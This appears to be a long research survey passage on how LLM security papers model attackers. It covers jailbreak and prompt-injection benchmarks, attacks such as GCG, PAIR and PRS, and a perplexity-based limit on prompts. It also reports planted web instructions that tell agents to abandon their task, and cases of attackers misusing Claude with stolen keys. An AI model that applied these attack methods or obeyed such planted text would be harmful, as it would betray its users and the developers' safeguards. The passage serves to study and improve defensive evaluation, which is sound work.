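In a 2025 survey of prompt security, Hanbin Hong and colleagues complain that most papers introduce their own threat definitions, cost assumptions, datasets and measures, which are often incompatible. (The survey is titled *SoK*, for "systematization of knowledge", as is the separate survey of jailbreak robustness.) As a remedy, they propose threat profiles that software can read. Each profile would record assumptions about the attacker that papers often leave unstated, such as the attack budget, the limit on queries and any access to side channels.

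The survey lists the usual attacker goal, knowledge, permitted actions and budget, and adds the need to avoid detection and the form of the interaction (one message, a conversation or planted text). Recording all of these would have made visible the mismatch between the queries researchers counted for GCG and those they counted for PAIR.

A profile is useful only if people fill it in. Hong's team criticises public jailbreak collections for rarely recording the attacker's abilities or costs. But its own collection of 445,752 jailbreak examples labels only whether a prompt is a jailbreak, where it came from and which tactic it uses.

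MLCommons went further and fixed the attacker as well. In its benchmark, the attacker sends one text message to a model and sees one reply, with no access to the weights or system prompt. The first full release used 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, 12 attacks from earlier work and eight open-weight models. Maple and colleagues left one attack out of the results because the judge could not handle it. They sent each request to the models both plainly and in altered form, so that they could separate the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary failures:

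resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack.

Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three large models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. The benchmark can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

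The judge's errors are a serious problem for this benchmark. On responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's replies as unsafe, yet the benchmark's overall figure under attack was only 18.65%. The judge's error rates on the benchmark must therefore be quite different from those on the labelled sample, so nobody can use the sample to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, but think the judge is consistent enough to compare models.

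A common programme hasn't made results comparable over time either. An earlier release reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, requests and attacks and a different judge, so the fall to 7.57 points doesn't show that models became safer.

MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train models on them and real attackers can't use them. Approved auditors can inspect the records. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game, but it conflicts with Schwinn and colleagues' request for public code and prevents most readers from checking how strong the common attacker is.

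### A shared standard can preserve a weak attacker

The main objection to this view is that researchers may agree on an attacker who is too weak. The MLCommons benchmark leaves out multi-turn conversations, agents that use tools, images, attempts to extract the system prompt, and attackers who can alter the model or its training data. Its attacker also can't read a refusal and try something else. If developers and customers adopt the benchmark, they may treat that attacker as standard, and a model could earn better grades each year while remaining easy to break over several turns.

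Luo and Han's study shows how a careful comparison can have this effect. They chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models and used them to compare combinations of defences. Their most secure combination reduced success rates by 97.4% on average, but they acknowledge that their selection may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences. One of the five is called "Adaptive" because its inventors adjusted their attacks to each model, but in these tests it consisted of one template and one suffix copied from the inventors' code. Luo and Han had reasons for choosing this way, since testing every attack on every defence would take too many resources and picking attacks to beat particular defences could look unfair. Their rules made the comparison more even, but left out the kind of attacker that had defeated most of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues.

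Supporters of common tests can reply that using a limited test does not amount to claiming robustness. Maple and colleagues list what they excluded and say that the limits apply only to this release of the benchmark. A good score means that a model resisted certain one-message attacks, which is worth knowing, and a careful reader won't take it to mean more.

This is a fair defence of the people who wrote the benchmark, but a stated scope prevents misreading only if later papers repeat it along with the score. The benchmark grades its results from "Poor" to "Excellent", and a grade is easy to quote without the list of exclusions. A later survey did much the same with StruQ when it left out the GCG result.

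The field could get most of the benefits of common conventions by standardising what researchers must report rather than which attack they run. They could always state who controls the system prompt, how many calls they made to the target and to other models, which settings they tried and how they judged success. A team could still design a strong new attack for each defence and publish its success rate after one, ten and 100 calls.

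The hidden-key test that Schwinn and colleagues propose is another compromise. It fixes the goal and the criterion for success but lets attackers use any method.

To rank defences, researchers have to run the same attacks on all of them, with the same model and budget, and then add attacks designed for each one. Better reporting alone would not show which of two defences is stronger if each team had attacked only its own. The published figures for MetaSecAlign would still differ, although readers could more easily see why.

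## The view that the standard attacker is not the one deployed systems face

Equal budgets and fuller reporting make results easier to compare, but researchers could adopt both and still test an attacker that no company will ever face. Some critics therefore object less to the usual attacker's overall strength than to its mix of abilities. For example, they say it has access to a model's weights, which real attackers lack, but cannot hold a long conversation with the model, as real attackers can.

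### What companies let outsiders do

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They asked what an outsider could see and change, then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data to make a model worse, and in a backdoor attack the tampering plants a trigger for a particular error. Evasion means altering an input so that the model misclassifies it, and model stealing means copying a model by querying it. Membership inference and attribute inference reveal facts about the training data.

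All six attacks were possible at some of the respondents' organisations, but research papers often gave the attacker more access than outsiders had. The access that white-box evasion needs was reported by 4.1% of respondents, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. In one set of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. At most about a tenth of respondents took that large a share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

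Outsiders could send no queries to 36.5% of the systems, fewer than 100 to about 16%, and unlimited queries to about 16%. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks needed a number in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. However, the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher or absent, which was the case for about 24% of respondents.

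The survey ran from April to July 2023, before most companies had deployed agents, and it excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Its figures therefore describe classifiers better than LLMs. Anyone can query a public chatbot or download the weights of an open model, so the 4.1% figure for white-box access probably doesn't apply to LLMs. In addition, respondents could report only the types of access they knew about.

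### Attackers who guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers rarely need the mathematics in research papers because simple tricks still work. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been uncertain about. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

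This evidence can't settle the title's question of whether real attackers compute gradients. A finished web page doesn't show whether its maker computed a gradient, and a page that fooled the detector completely would not appear in a sample of uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues admit this in their slides, where their answer to the question is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their other two cases concern the defenses an attacker has to overcome and the effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on large numbers of queries. The spammer gets no immediate verdict to learn from. A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector ranked teams by the number of queries they used, which did not reflect how long they took. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution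 first and the winner submitted last. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Researchers can inherit this claim about attackers as easily as they inherit an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, correctly cites the claim for the absence of concrete evidence. It then uses that absence to argue for its own method, which needs fewer resources than other defences, and this goes further than the evidence supports. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection by modelling an attacker who follows a procedure much like GCG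 but chooses changes at random. This tests whether the gradients matter, regardless of what real attackers do.

### The same complaint about jailbreaks

*How (not) to hack AI*, a talk at a workshop of the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, applied a similar criticism to LLMs. People can write a jailbreak by hand far more easily than craft a misleading image. The speaker accepted that researchers should study worst-case attackers who use advanced optimisation, but argued that such work takes up a disproportionate share of the literature and that few researchers check whether the jailbreaks it finds matter for safety.

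The speaker also complained that researchers had mostly ignored attackers who work over several messages, although such attackers are very common, and that benchmarks lagged behind developers' policies. Newer models lecture and refuse less often, so a test that counts any response other than a refusal as a successful attack may be measuring a deliberate choice by the developer. The speaker thought that early papers on agents had specified the attacker badly and that more recent benchmarks did better.

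Contest data give some support to the point about conversations. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a jailbreak challenge in which participants could use any technique. Among attempts that used a single technique, the most common approach was to present the request in a harmless-looking context (51 attempts). Gradually leading the model astray succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, and tricks of wording succeeded in 12 of 41. These numbers are too small to show which technique works best, but they show that people commonly try gradual attacks when they aren't limited to one message.

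### Limiting attackers to likely text

Researchers could also make the attacker more realistic by restricting what it may write. GCG produces suffixes that look like gibberish, while PAIR produces readable prompts, and a table of success rates does not show this difference. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring every jailbreak to be text that is reasonably likely to occur.

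To measure likelihood, they built a very simple language model from one trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and Reddit posts. It counts how often each token follows each other token. The probability of a token is the count of the pair divided by the count of the first token, with one added to each pair's count so that a pair missing from the data is very unlikely but not impossible. They then slide a window of eight tokens along the message and calculate its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is:

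perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7),

where P₁ to P₇ are the probabilities of the seven pairs in the window. A message breaks the rule if the perplexity of a window reaches 38,276. They chose this ceiling so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

In the rest of the threat model, the attacker may use the model's weights but can send only one message and can't change the system prompt or write the start of the answer. Boreiko and colleagues don't cap the attacker's computation, but they report how much each attack used.

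They ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests. Under the rule, the original GCG almost never succeeded, and neither did PRS, which searches at random for a suffix to put inside a handwritten template. The rule had little effect on the other three attacks, which were designed to produce fluent text. The researchers then adapted all five attacks to keep only candidates that pass the rule. The table gives average success rates.

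| Attack | No rule | Adapted to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

If the published attacks had not been adapted to the rule, the fluent ones would have ranked first. After adaptation, PRS and GCG led again. The rule's effect varied by model. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it reduced the success rate of PRS from 82% to 63%, and in a smaller test on that model, the adapted attack needed only about 1.5 times the computation of the original. A stricter ceiling kept the success rate of PRS on that model to roughly 25%, but it would also reject one ordinary text in 20.

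Few real attackers are likely to face a perplexity limit. Some may, since Boreiko and colleagues report that the chip company NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check for deployed systems. But this particular limit would be hard to use in a multilingual service, because it rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish.

Skilled attackers don't voluntarily keep to likely text either. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 used ciphers, and most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Casual users probably do stay within the limit most of the time, since *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the jailbreaks people attempt in real conversations are not significantly more complex than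 ordinary chats.

The rule is therefore best understood as a defence that a company might install. It makes a good test in that role because it takes few resources to run, anyone can inspect it, and it applies equally to every attack. As a description of attackers, however, it lacks the kind of practical motivation that Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018, when they criticised similar limits in image research.

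### Real attackers, field by field

Since 2025, researchers and companies have published much more about what attackers do to LLMs outside the laboratory, enough for a rough comparison with each part of the standard threat model.

In prompt-injection benchmarks, the attacker is usually a stranger who wants to make an agent do something that harms its user. Many of the instructions people plant on the web have a milder purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. The sites' own operators had written 80.6% of those found in the main web archive. Many operators wanted to keep AI systems away from their content, detect bots or improve somebody's reputation.

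Google searched the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mostly pranks, advice to AI readers, self-promotion and attempts to deter bots. It saw only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found more serious goals in its own data. It classed 14.2% of cases as attempts to destroy data, and some pages were designed to force an agent to pay. But in the largest group, 28.6%, the goal was only to make the model produce something irrelevant. The most elaborate page was designed to get a scam past an automated advertisement checker, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed checker.

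Serious malicious users want more than the single harmful answer that a jailbreak benchmark tests for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used the company's language model, Claude, to carry out much of a break-in, from finding weak systems to extracting the data. Anthropic picked the most notable cases and states that they are not typical.

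Someone who plants text on a public page often won't know which model will read it or what happened afterwards. Most adaptive tests assume an attacker who knows more than this. A malicious user of a hosted model can see its replies, and may also be able to hide their identity by using someone else's credentials. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker used a stolen API key, the credential that lets a program use a paid model, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key gave no access to the weights, so the label "black-box" still applies. But threat models that assume the provider can recognise and ban an attacker don't account for stolen credentials.

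Planted text on the web is repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and that 99% of cases contained a direct instruction to abandon the model's task. This looks like the weak, old attack that many papers still use as a baseline, and it rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance never exceeded 8%, and it was about 1% or lower when the model received the page with its structure intact.

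However, the attacks found in these studies resemble published ones partly because of how the researchers searched. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 phrases compiled or extended from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations. Google also began with well-known phrases and warns that it might have missed unusual ones. Both searches would probably have missed an instruction disguised as background information, like those Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote. So studies of real attackers, which might correct the assumptions in earlier research, have inherited some of them.

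Most people who plant instructions seem to put very little effort into them. Three quarters of the pages that Unit 42 found contained a single injected prompt, although the advertisement scam made 24 attempts on one page. By contrast, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group was evading ordinary security software, not an LLM defence, but it had the feedback and patience that researchers assume in adaptive tests. In an earlier analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems, and no longer in technical skill.

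Anthropic can report only the attackers it caught, the web searches left out most social media, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the attacks it counts. Despite these limits, the sources make it unlikely that any single attacker could represent all those that deployed systems face. A static list of old injections imitates the common, careless attacker on the web fairly well, but it poorly imitates the few who could do the most damage.

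### The case for testing against the worst attacker

Supporters of worst-case testing can accept nearly all of this evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves note that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works. If so, attackers on the web use crude methods partly because those are enough, or because few targets have been worth more effort. The evidence doesn't show what the same people would do once a defence had stopped those methods.

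Attackers also improve. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expects both their number and their sophistication to grow as agents become more valuable targets and AI makes attacks cheaper. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, argues generally that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Attackers' access changes too, because keys get stolen and companies alter their settings. For that reason, Grosse and colleagues advise against security assessments that depend on how a system happens to be configured, even though they want more realistic assumptions about attackers.

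The strongest argument extends the reasoning behind Kerckhoffs's principle from what an attacker knows to everything an attacker can do. If a strong attacker can carry out every attack available to a weaker one with the same goal, then a system that resists all of the strong attacker's attacks must also resist all of the weaker one's.

The argument fails when a real attacker can do something outside S. The attacker in the N-gram threat model may study the weights but can send only one message. A user who knows nothing about the weights but can send 20 messages has some attacks outside S, so that user is not just a weaker version of the same attacker. A model could pass a test against the first attacker perfectly and still fail against the second. The original GCG attacker can try 256,000 candidate suffixes but also cannot send a second message, and more computing power in the test would not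 change that.

There is also the practical difficulty that no experiment tries everything in S. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG, the only one of their five attacks that needs white-box access, succeeded on 1% of requests to the smallest Llama 3.2 model. PRS, which doesn't need that access, succeeded on 95%. Anyone who ran only GCG and inferred that the model was safe from attackers with less access would have been badly wrong.

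Like Nasr and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues see some value in defences that stop only weak attackers, because those attackers are more common. That would not justify calling such a defence robust, and a company whose agents can move money or read private mail also has to worry about stronger, rarer attackers.

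## The view that hard problems and incentives cause weak tests

Few researchers would deny that an agent with access to a bank account needs testing against a strong attacker. Some think weak tests are common anyway because strong ones are hard to design, hard to score and poorly rewarded. On this view, researchers copy attackers from earlier papers because they have no good way to build new ones, and telling them to stop would change little.

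### Why the tests are hard

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) argue that research on attacking and defending LLMs is making no real progress because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers. Nicholas Carlini worked on both this paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*, so a researcher can hold this view and still demand much stronger tests.

The first difficulty is that harm has no formal definition. A program can count how often a classifier gives the wrong label, but jailbreak researchers have to decide whether free text is harmful, and they usually use another LLM as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that this is circular. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score. Human judges struggle too, since a non-expert can't tell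 whether bomb-making instructions would work. *GuidedBench* examined 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that their scoring systems lacked criteria for individual requests.

The attacker also has no natural limit. In image research, the attacker starts with a picture x whose correct label is y, and looks for an altered picture x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where f is the classifier. The second condition is a perturbation bound. It says that no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and its purpose is to keep y the correct answer. Without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". That answer is an error only because the attacker started from a cat.

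A jailbreaker looks for a prompt p such that

f(p) ∈ H,

where f is now the chatbot and H is the set of harmful answers. H stays the same whatever the prompt. The attacker has no original input whose meaning must survive, so there is nothing to measure a distance from. Zou and colleagues reasoned in the same way when they allowed any change to the prompt in principle. Researchers can still impose a limit, as Boreiko and colleagues did with their rule on likely text, but they have to justify it on other grounds.

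Setting no limits on the attacker also causes problems. Asking a model to repeat a harmful passage already in the prompt satisfies the formula but reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Retraining would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, because the attacker could just make it inaccurate. It makes more sense against an LLM, where the attacker wants dangerous information and doesn't care what else the model forgets.

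The limit on pixel changes was useful as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails against tiny changes is certainly not robust. It also let everyone compare methods under the same limit, though it was never a realistic description of attackers. LLM researchers have no equally obvious minimum test.

These points fit prompt injection less well. Rando and colleagues say that success is hard to define there too, but they acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear and that a program can check whether an agent sent an email. AgentDojo already checked attacks this way in 2024, and researchers still ran its fixed attacks against new defences. The difficulty of defining harm can't explain why they did so, but the endless variety of texts an attacker might plant could.

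The third difficulty is that attacks on text are hard to search for automatically. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels gradually in the direction the gradient indicates, but text consists of separate tokens, and Rando and colleagues describe searches like GCG as close to random. The tricks skilled people use, such as role-play or long conversations, are hard to express as a quantity that a program can maximise.

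This part of the argument has become outdated fastest. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests held back from the search, compared with at most 50% for the older methods. Most of the improvement came from recombining parts of published attacks and tuning their settings, so borrowing from earlier papers made the test stronger in this case.

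Finally, companies update closed models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat an experiment. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine common faults. About half the papers studied the security of LLMs, and the rest used LLMs for tasks such as finding software bugs. Every paper had at least one fault, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults found. More than a fifth didn't identify the exact model they used. In the team's own experiments, a model's resistance to jailbreaks changed with its version and with how precisely its weights were stored. Researchers can't stop a company from changing its model, but they can record the version and date, so some of the difficulty in repeating experiments comes from poor reporting and not from a hard problem.

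### Replies to the technical argument

One of the four alternative views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has chosen a more worthwhile problem. Researchers could have limited jailbreakers to a short prefix or a few changed words, but they preferred to study attackers as they are. Rando and colleagues reply that a paper should state whether it exposes a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. A real danger can be worth demonstrating even when nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formally defined problems, much as Schwinn and colleagues do.

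Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. A classifier must recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to withhold instructions for explosives in every context. Those instructions are forbidden whatever the input, which makes the rule simpler but also removes the natural limit on how an attacker can change the input. An attacker can still divide a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so even this simpler rule is difficult to define and test.

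Some companies think it may be enough to make failures rare by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but object that it keeps outsiders from testing the system properly. They also accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but argue that most models still produce harmful answers under the worst ones, and that nobody can tell how much has improved without reliable tests.

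They write that many tests of defences in image research still lack rigour, even though the problems there were well defined. Ill-defined problems therefore can't be the whole reason for weak tests.

### What authors and reviewers reward

Rando's April 2025 blog post, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, adds an argument about incentives by comparing jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed to classify pictures more accurately. The typical paper it criticises uses a variant of a known attack to raise the success rate by 5% on models already known to be vulnerable. In software security, by contrast, researchers did not write hundreds of papers on further variants after an early article explained how to exploit buffer overflows, a common programming error. The contributions that mattered were new kinds of exploit and new defences.

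The post also notes that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. If so, researchers have a reason to publish new attacks but little reason to adopt each other's.

Rando records several replies from colleagues. Some said that even incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but thought that researchers should, when they can, choose problems where their work might make more difference. Others said that deployed systems were becoming more robust. Rando accepted this and attributed most of the improvement to closed systems with many components. A third reply was that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it.

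Researchers can partly measure what reviewers reward. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the praise and criticism in reviews of 4,000 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Complaints about novelty had the strongest association with a paper's score (an average coefficient of 0.47), followed by complaints about experiments (0.32). Weak or missing baselines were among the most common complaints about experiments.

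These results give researchers mixed incentives. Reviewers may say that months of careful work attacking another team's defence with known methods isn't new, but they may also criticise a paper that proposes a defence and barely tests it. The associations are also weak. A model that predicted the score range from all these features reached 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the length of the reviewers' comments alone gave 0.43.

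Reviewers have been asking for comparisons for years. *COMPARE* (Singh, Singh and Goyal, 2021) examined 117 reviews of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 and found 143 sentences about comparisons with other work, 101 of them about baselines. In 53 sentences the reviewer wanted more state-of-the-art baselines in general, and in 27 the reviewer named one. AI reviewers may add to the pressure. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), three LLMs reviewed 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, and complaints about missing baselines were more common in their reviews than in the human ones.

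This evidence covers machine learning in general, and a "baseline" in a defence paper may be a rival defence rather than an attack. The evidence shows that reviewers want comparisons, but not that they want old, weak attackers. A request to compare against the state of the art could even lead to a stronger test. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) suggests that reviewers may ask for results on an established benchmark whether or not it suits the paper. This is plausible, but the paper argues the point without counting how often it happens.

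### Lock-in

Even if every reviewer were sensible, researchers might keep using an old test because everyone else does. Economists call this lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies with increasing returns, meaning that they improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can then commit everyone to a technology that isn't necessarily the best.

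An earlier version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows how this happens. Two kinds of people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One kind naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. For someone who prefers B, the payoffs are

A: a + s·n_A
B: b + s·n_B

where b is greater than a, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the benefit from each of them. This person will nevertheless choose A once

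n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

After that, everybody chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

The same calculation works for a suite of attacks. Suppose a research team would do ten extra days' work to use a new suite, because it would learn more about its defence. Suppose also that each earlier paper on a suite saves the team half a day, because the team can copy a published result instead of rerunning the experiment. The team will then stay with the old suite if that suite leads by more than 20 papers. When the team publishes, it adds another result for others to copy, so the next team has less work to do if it also uses the old suite.

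*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) attributes the QWERTY standard to three conditions, each of which has a rough counterpart here. A keyboard was worth more to an employer if typists already knew it, just as a success rate is more useful when it can be compared with others from the same test suite. The cost of using a keyboard fell as it spread. Retraining typists was also expensive, much as rewriting test code and rerunning every baseline takes a lot of work.

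The parallel is imperfect because a research team can run both the old suite and the new one, while an office is unlikely to want two keyboards on every desk. The old suite can keep out the new one only if it uses up the time or money the new one needs. A shared convention may also be useful. In one of Arthur's examples, drivers on an island benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road, whichever side that is.

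Lock-in is harmful only if a better option is available and people don't use it, which is difficult to prove. David's example depends on a rival keyboard being better, and he cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, notes that critics have seriously disputed the facts of this and other famous cases. Likewise, a researcher who used a static test in 2023 was not locked in if no practical adaptive test existed.

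Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, provide some evidence about how much work it takes to switch benchmarks. They studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements by a model), released between late 2022 and November 2024. Only 39% came with code that ran without changes, and another 29% ran after repairs. Even for working code, setting up and running the examples took about two hours on average. Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than those with no available code. Citations had no significant relation to standard measures of code quality, but they rose with the prominence of the best-known author (a correlation of 0.71).

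One would expect this if convenience and an early reputation helped a benchmark spread. But Chu and colleagues warn that prominent researchers may simply produce better benchmarks, and a citation doesn't prove that anyone ran the code. People who do run it may repair it in different ways, so two papers that name the same benchmark may report results from different tests.

A benchmark can also become outdated even as it grows more popular. In a 2026 conference talk, Fang and colleagues pointed out that a benchmark's attacks are fixed at release, while new attack papers keep appearing.

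### How to tell the explanations apart

Adaptive attacks that are easier to run offer a way to test these explanations, because each predicts a different response to them. If effort and computing power are the main obstacles, practice should change quickly once the tools exist. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) says that earlier adaptive attacks needed either a lot of human effort or unrealistic amounts of computing power, and presents a less demanding one. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an AI agent that found attacks effective against five families of models for under 120, presumably US dollars. *Claudini* comes with public code and argues that such automated attacks should become the minimum test for a defence. If this explanation is right, defence papers begun after these releases should usually include an adaptive attack, even if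 they keep the old requests and judge.

If lock-in is the cause, papers should still use old tests as their main evidence even when their authors could easily have run better ones. Old tests should also last longer where there are many earlier results than for new kinds of system with no results to compare against. Running an old test alongside a new one would not count as lock-in, since comparing results with earlier papers is a good reason to do so.

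If the problem is undefined, stronger attacks will not produce agreement. Two teams could run the same attack on the same model and still report different success rates because they disagree about what counts as harmful. In a human evaluation for the same paper, automated judges overestimated success rates by up to 213%. At that extreme, a true rate of 20% would be reported as 63%. Agreement should come sooner in prompt injection, where a program can often check whether the attacker's goal was met. But a checkable goal isn't enough, since results for MetaSecAlign still vary widely.

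If incentives cause weak tests, then tests should improve when conferences start to require adaptive attacks or to value careful retesting, even with the same tools.

It is too early to judge most of these predictions. *Claudini* and *AutoRISE* appeared in spring 2026, and many papers published later that year were probably designed before then. *Claudini* also attacks models whose weights are available, which doesn't help someone testing a closed agent. For prompt injection, Kurakin and colleagues found that most teams still withheld their adaptive attacks.

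Single papers won't settle the matter either. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on AdvBench requests two years after both appeared. Their targets included OpenAI's then-new GPT-OSS-20B. They were studying GCG itself, which explains the choice of attack. They may have chosen AdvBench because it was easy to use, because they wanted to compare results, or because there is no agreed definition of harm. Telling these causes apart would require counting what many papers used before and after better tools became available.

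## How much copying has been measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taken a sample of LLM security papers and recorded where each one got its attacker, budget and judge. Researchers have counted related things, including how often papers mention an attack, how often they make certain mistakes, and which attackers they assume. These counts show that a few attacks and datasets turn up very often, but it is only an inference that the papers also copied the assumptions behind them.

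### 376 papers that mention GCG

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. It covers 932 papers from 2023 to early 2026, drawn from the Promptfoo database of LLM vulnerabilities. The team used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every named attack on a finished model in each paper, leaving out attacks on training. The model found 6,366 mentions of such attacks across 863 papers. After the team merged different names for the same attack, 2,521 attacks remained.

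GCG came up in 376 of the 863 papers (44%), under 29 names. AutoDAN, a jailbreak that uses a genetic search to improve readable prompts, came up in 259 papers (30%), under 11 names. The average paper mentioned about seven attacks and presented one or two as its own, so roughly four in five mentions were of somebody else's attack.

People checked 200 of the language model's classifications and accepted 92% of them. An expert also read 13 papers to check for missed attacks. The model had found 76 of the 85 attacks described in them and listed none that weren't there. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, though the papers described them in as much detail as famous attacks like GCG. The method therefore slightly overstates the dominance of famous attacks, but not nearly enough to explain GCG's lead.

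The count of 376 covers papers that discuss GCG, whether or not they adopted the attacker in the GCG paper. Gemini was instructed to list every attack a paper discussed and to give the same label to attacks the paper cites, tests or builds on. A paper that lists GCG among related work therefore counts the same as one that reruns the attack with all its default settings.

The count also misses some copying. Gemini was told to ignore scoring methods, so borrowing a refusal-phrase judge would not count. Borrowing AdvBench would not count either, because it is a dataset, not an attack. A paper could therefore take its requests and its judge from the GCG paper without being one of the 376. The number of papers that inherited something from GCG could be higher or lower than 376.

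In their jailbreak comparison, Nguyen and colleagues borrowed from earlier papers in several ways that a count of mentions does not distinguish. They used the 50 AdvBench requests chosen for PAIR and explained that this avoids duplicates. They took the refusal-phrase judge from the GCG paper to compare it with other judges. To fit the computing power they had, they ran GCG for 250 steps instead of 500 and PAIR with three conversations instead of 20. For AutoDAN, they kept the code's default settings.

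### Which papers were in the database

Promptfoo does not publish its rules for choosing papers. To see how complete the database was, Iyer and colleagues looked up 102 papers cited in an independent survey. Of these, 76 fell outside the database's scope, and the database included only eight of the other 26. The techniques from the 18 missing papers still appeared in the data because other papers had described them.

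The database's focus on attacks matters more here than its gaps. The 76 excluded papers included work on defences, and critics of borrowed attacker assumptions mainly worry about how researchers test defences. The database can show which attacks are well known, but it is a poor source on which ones defence papers use.

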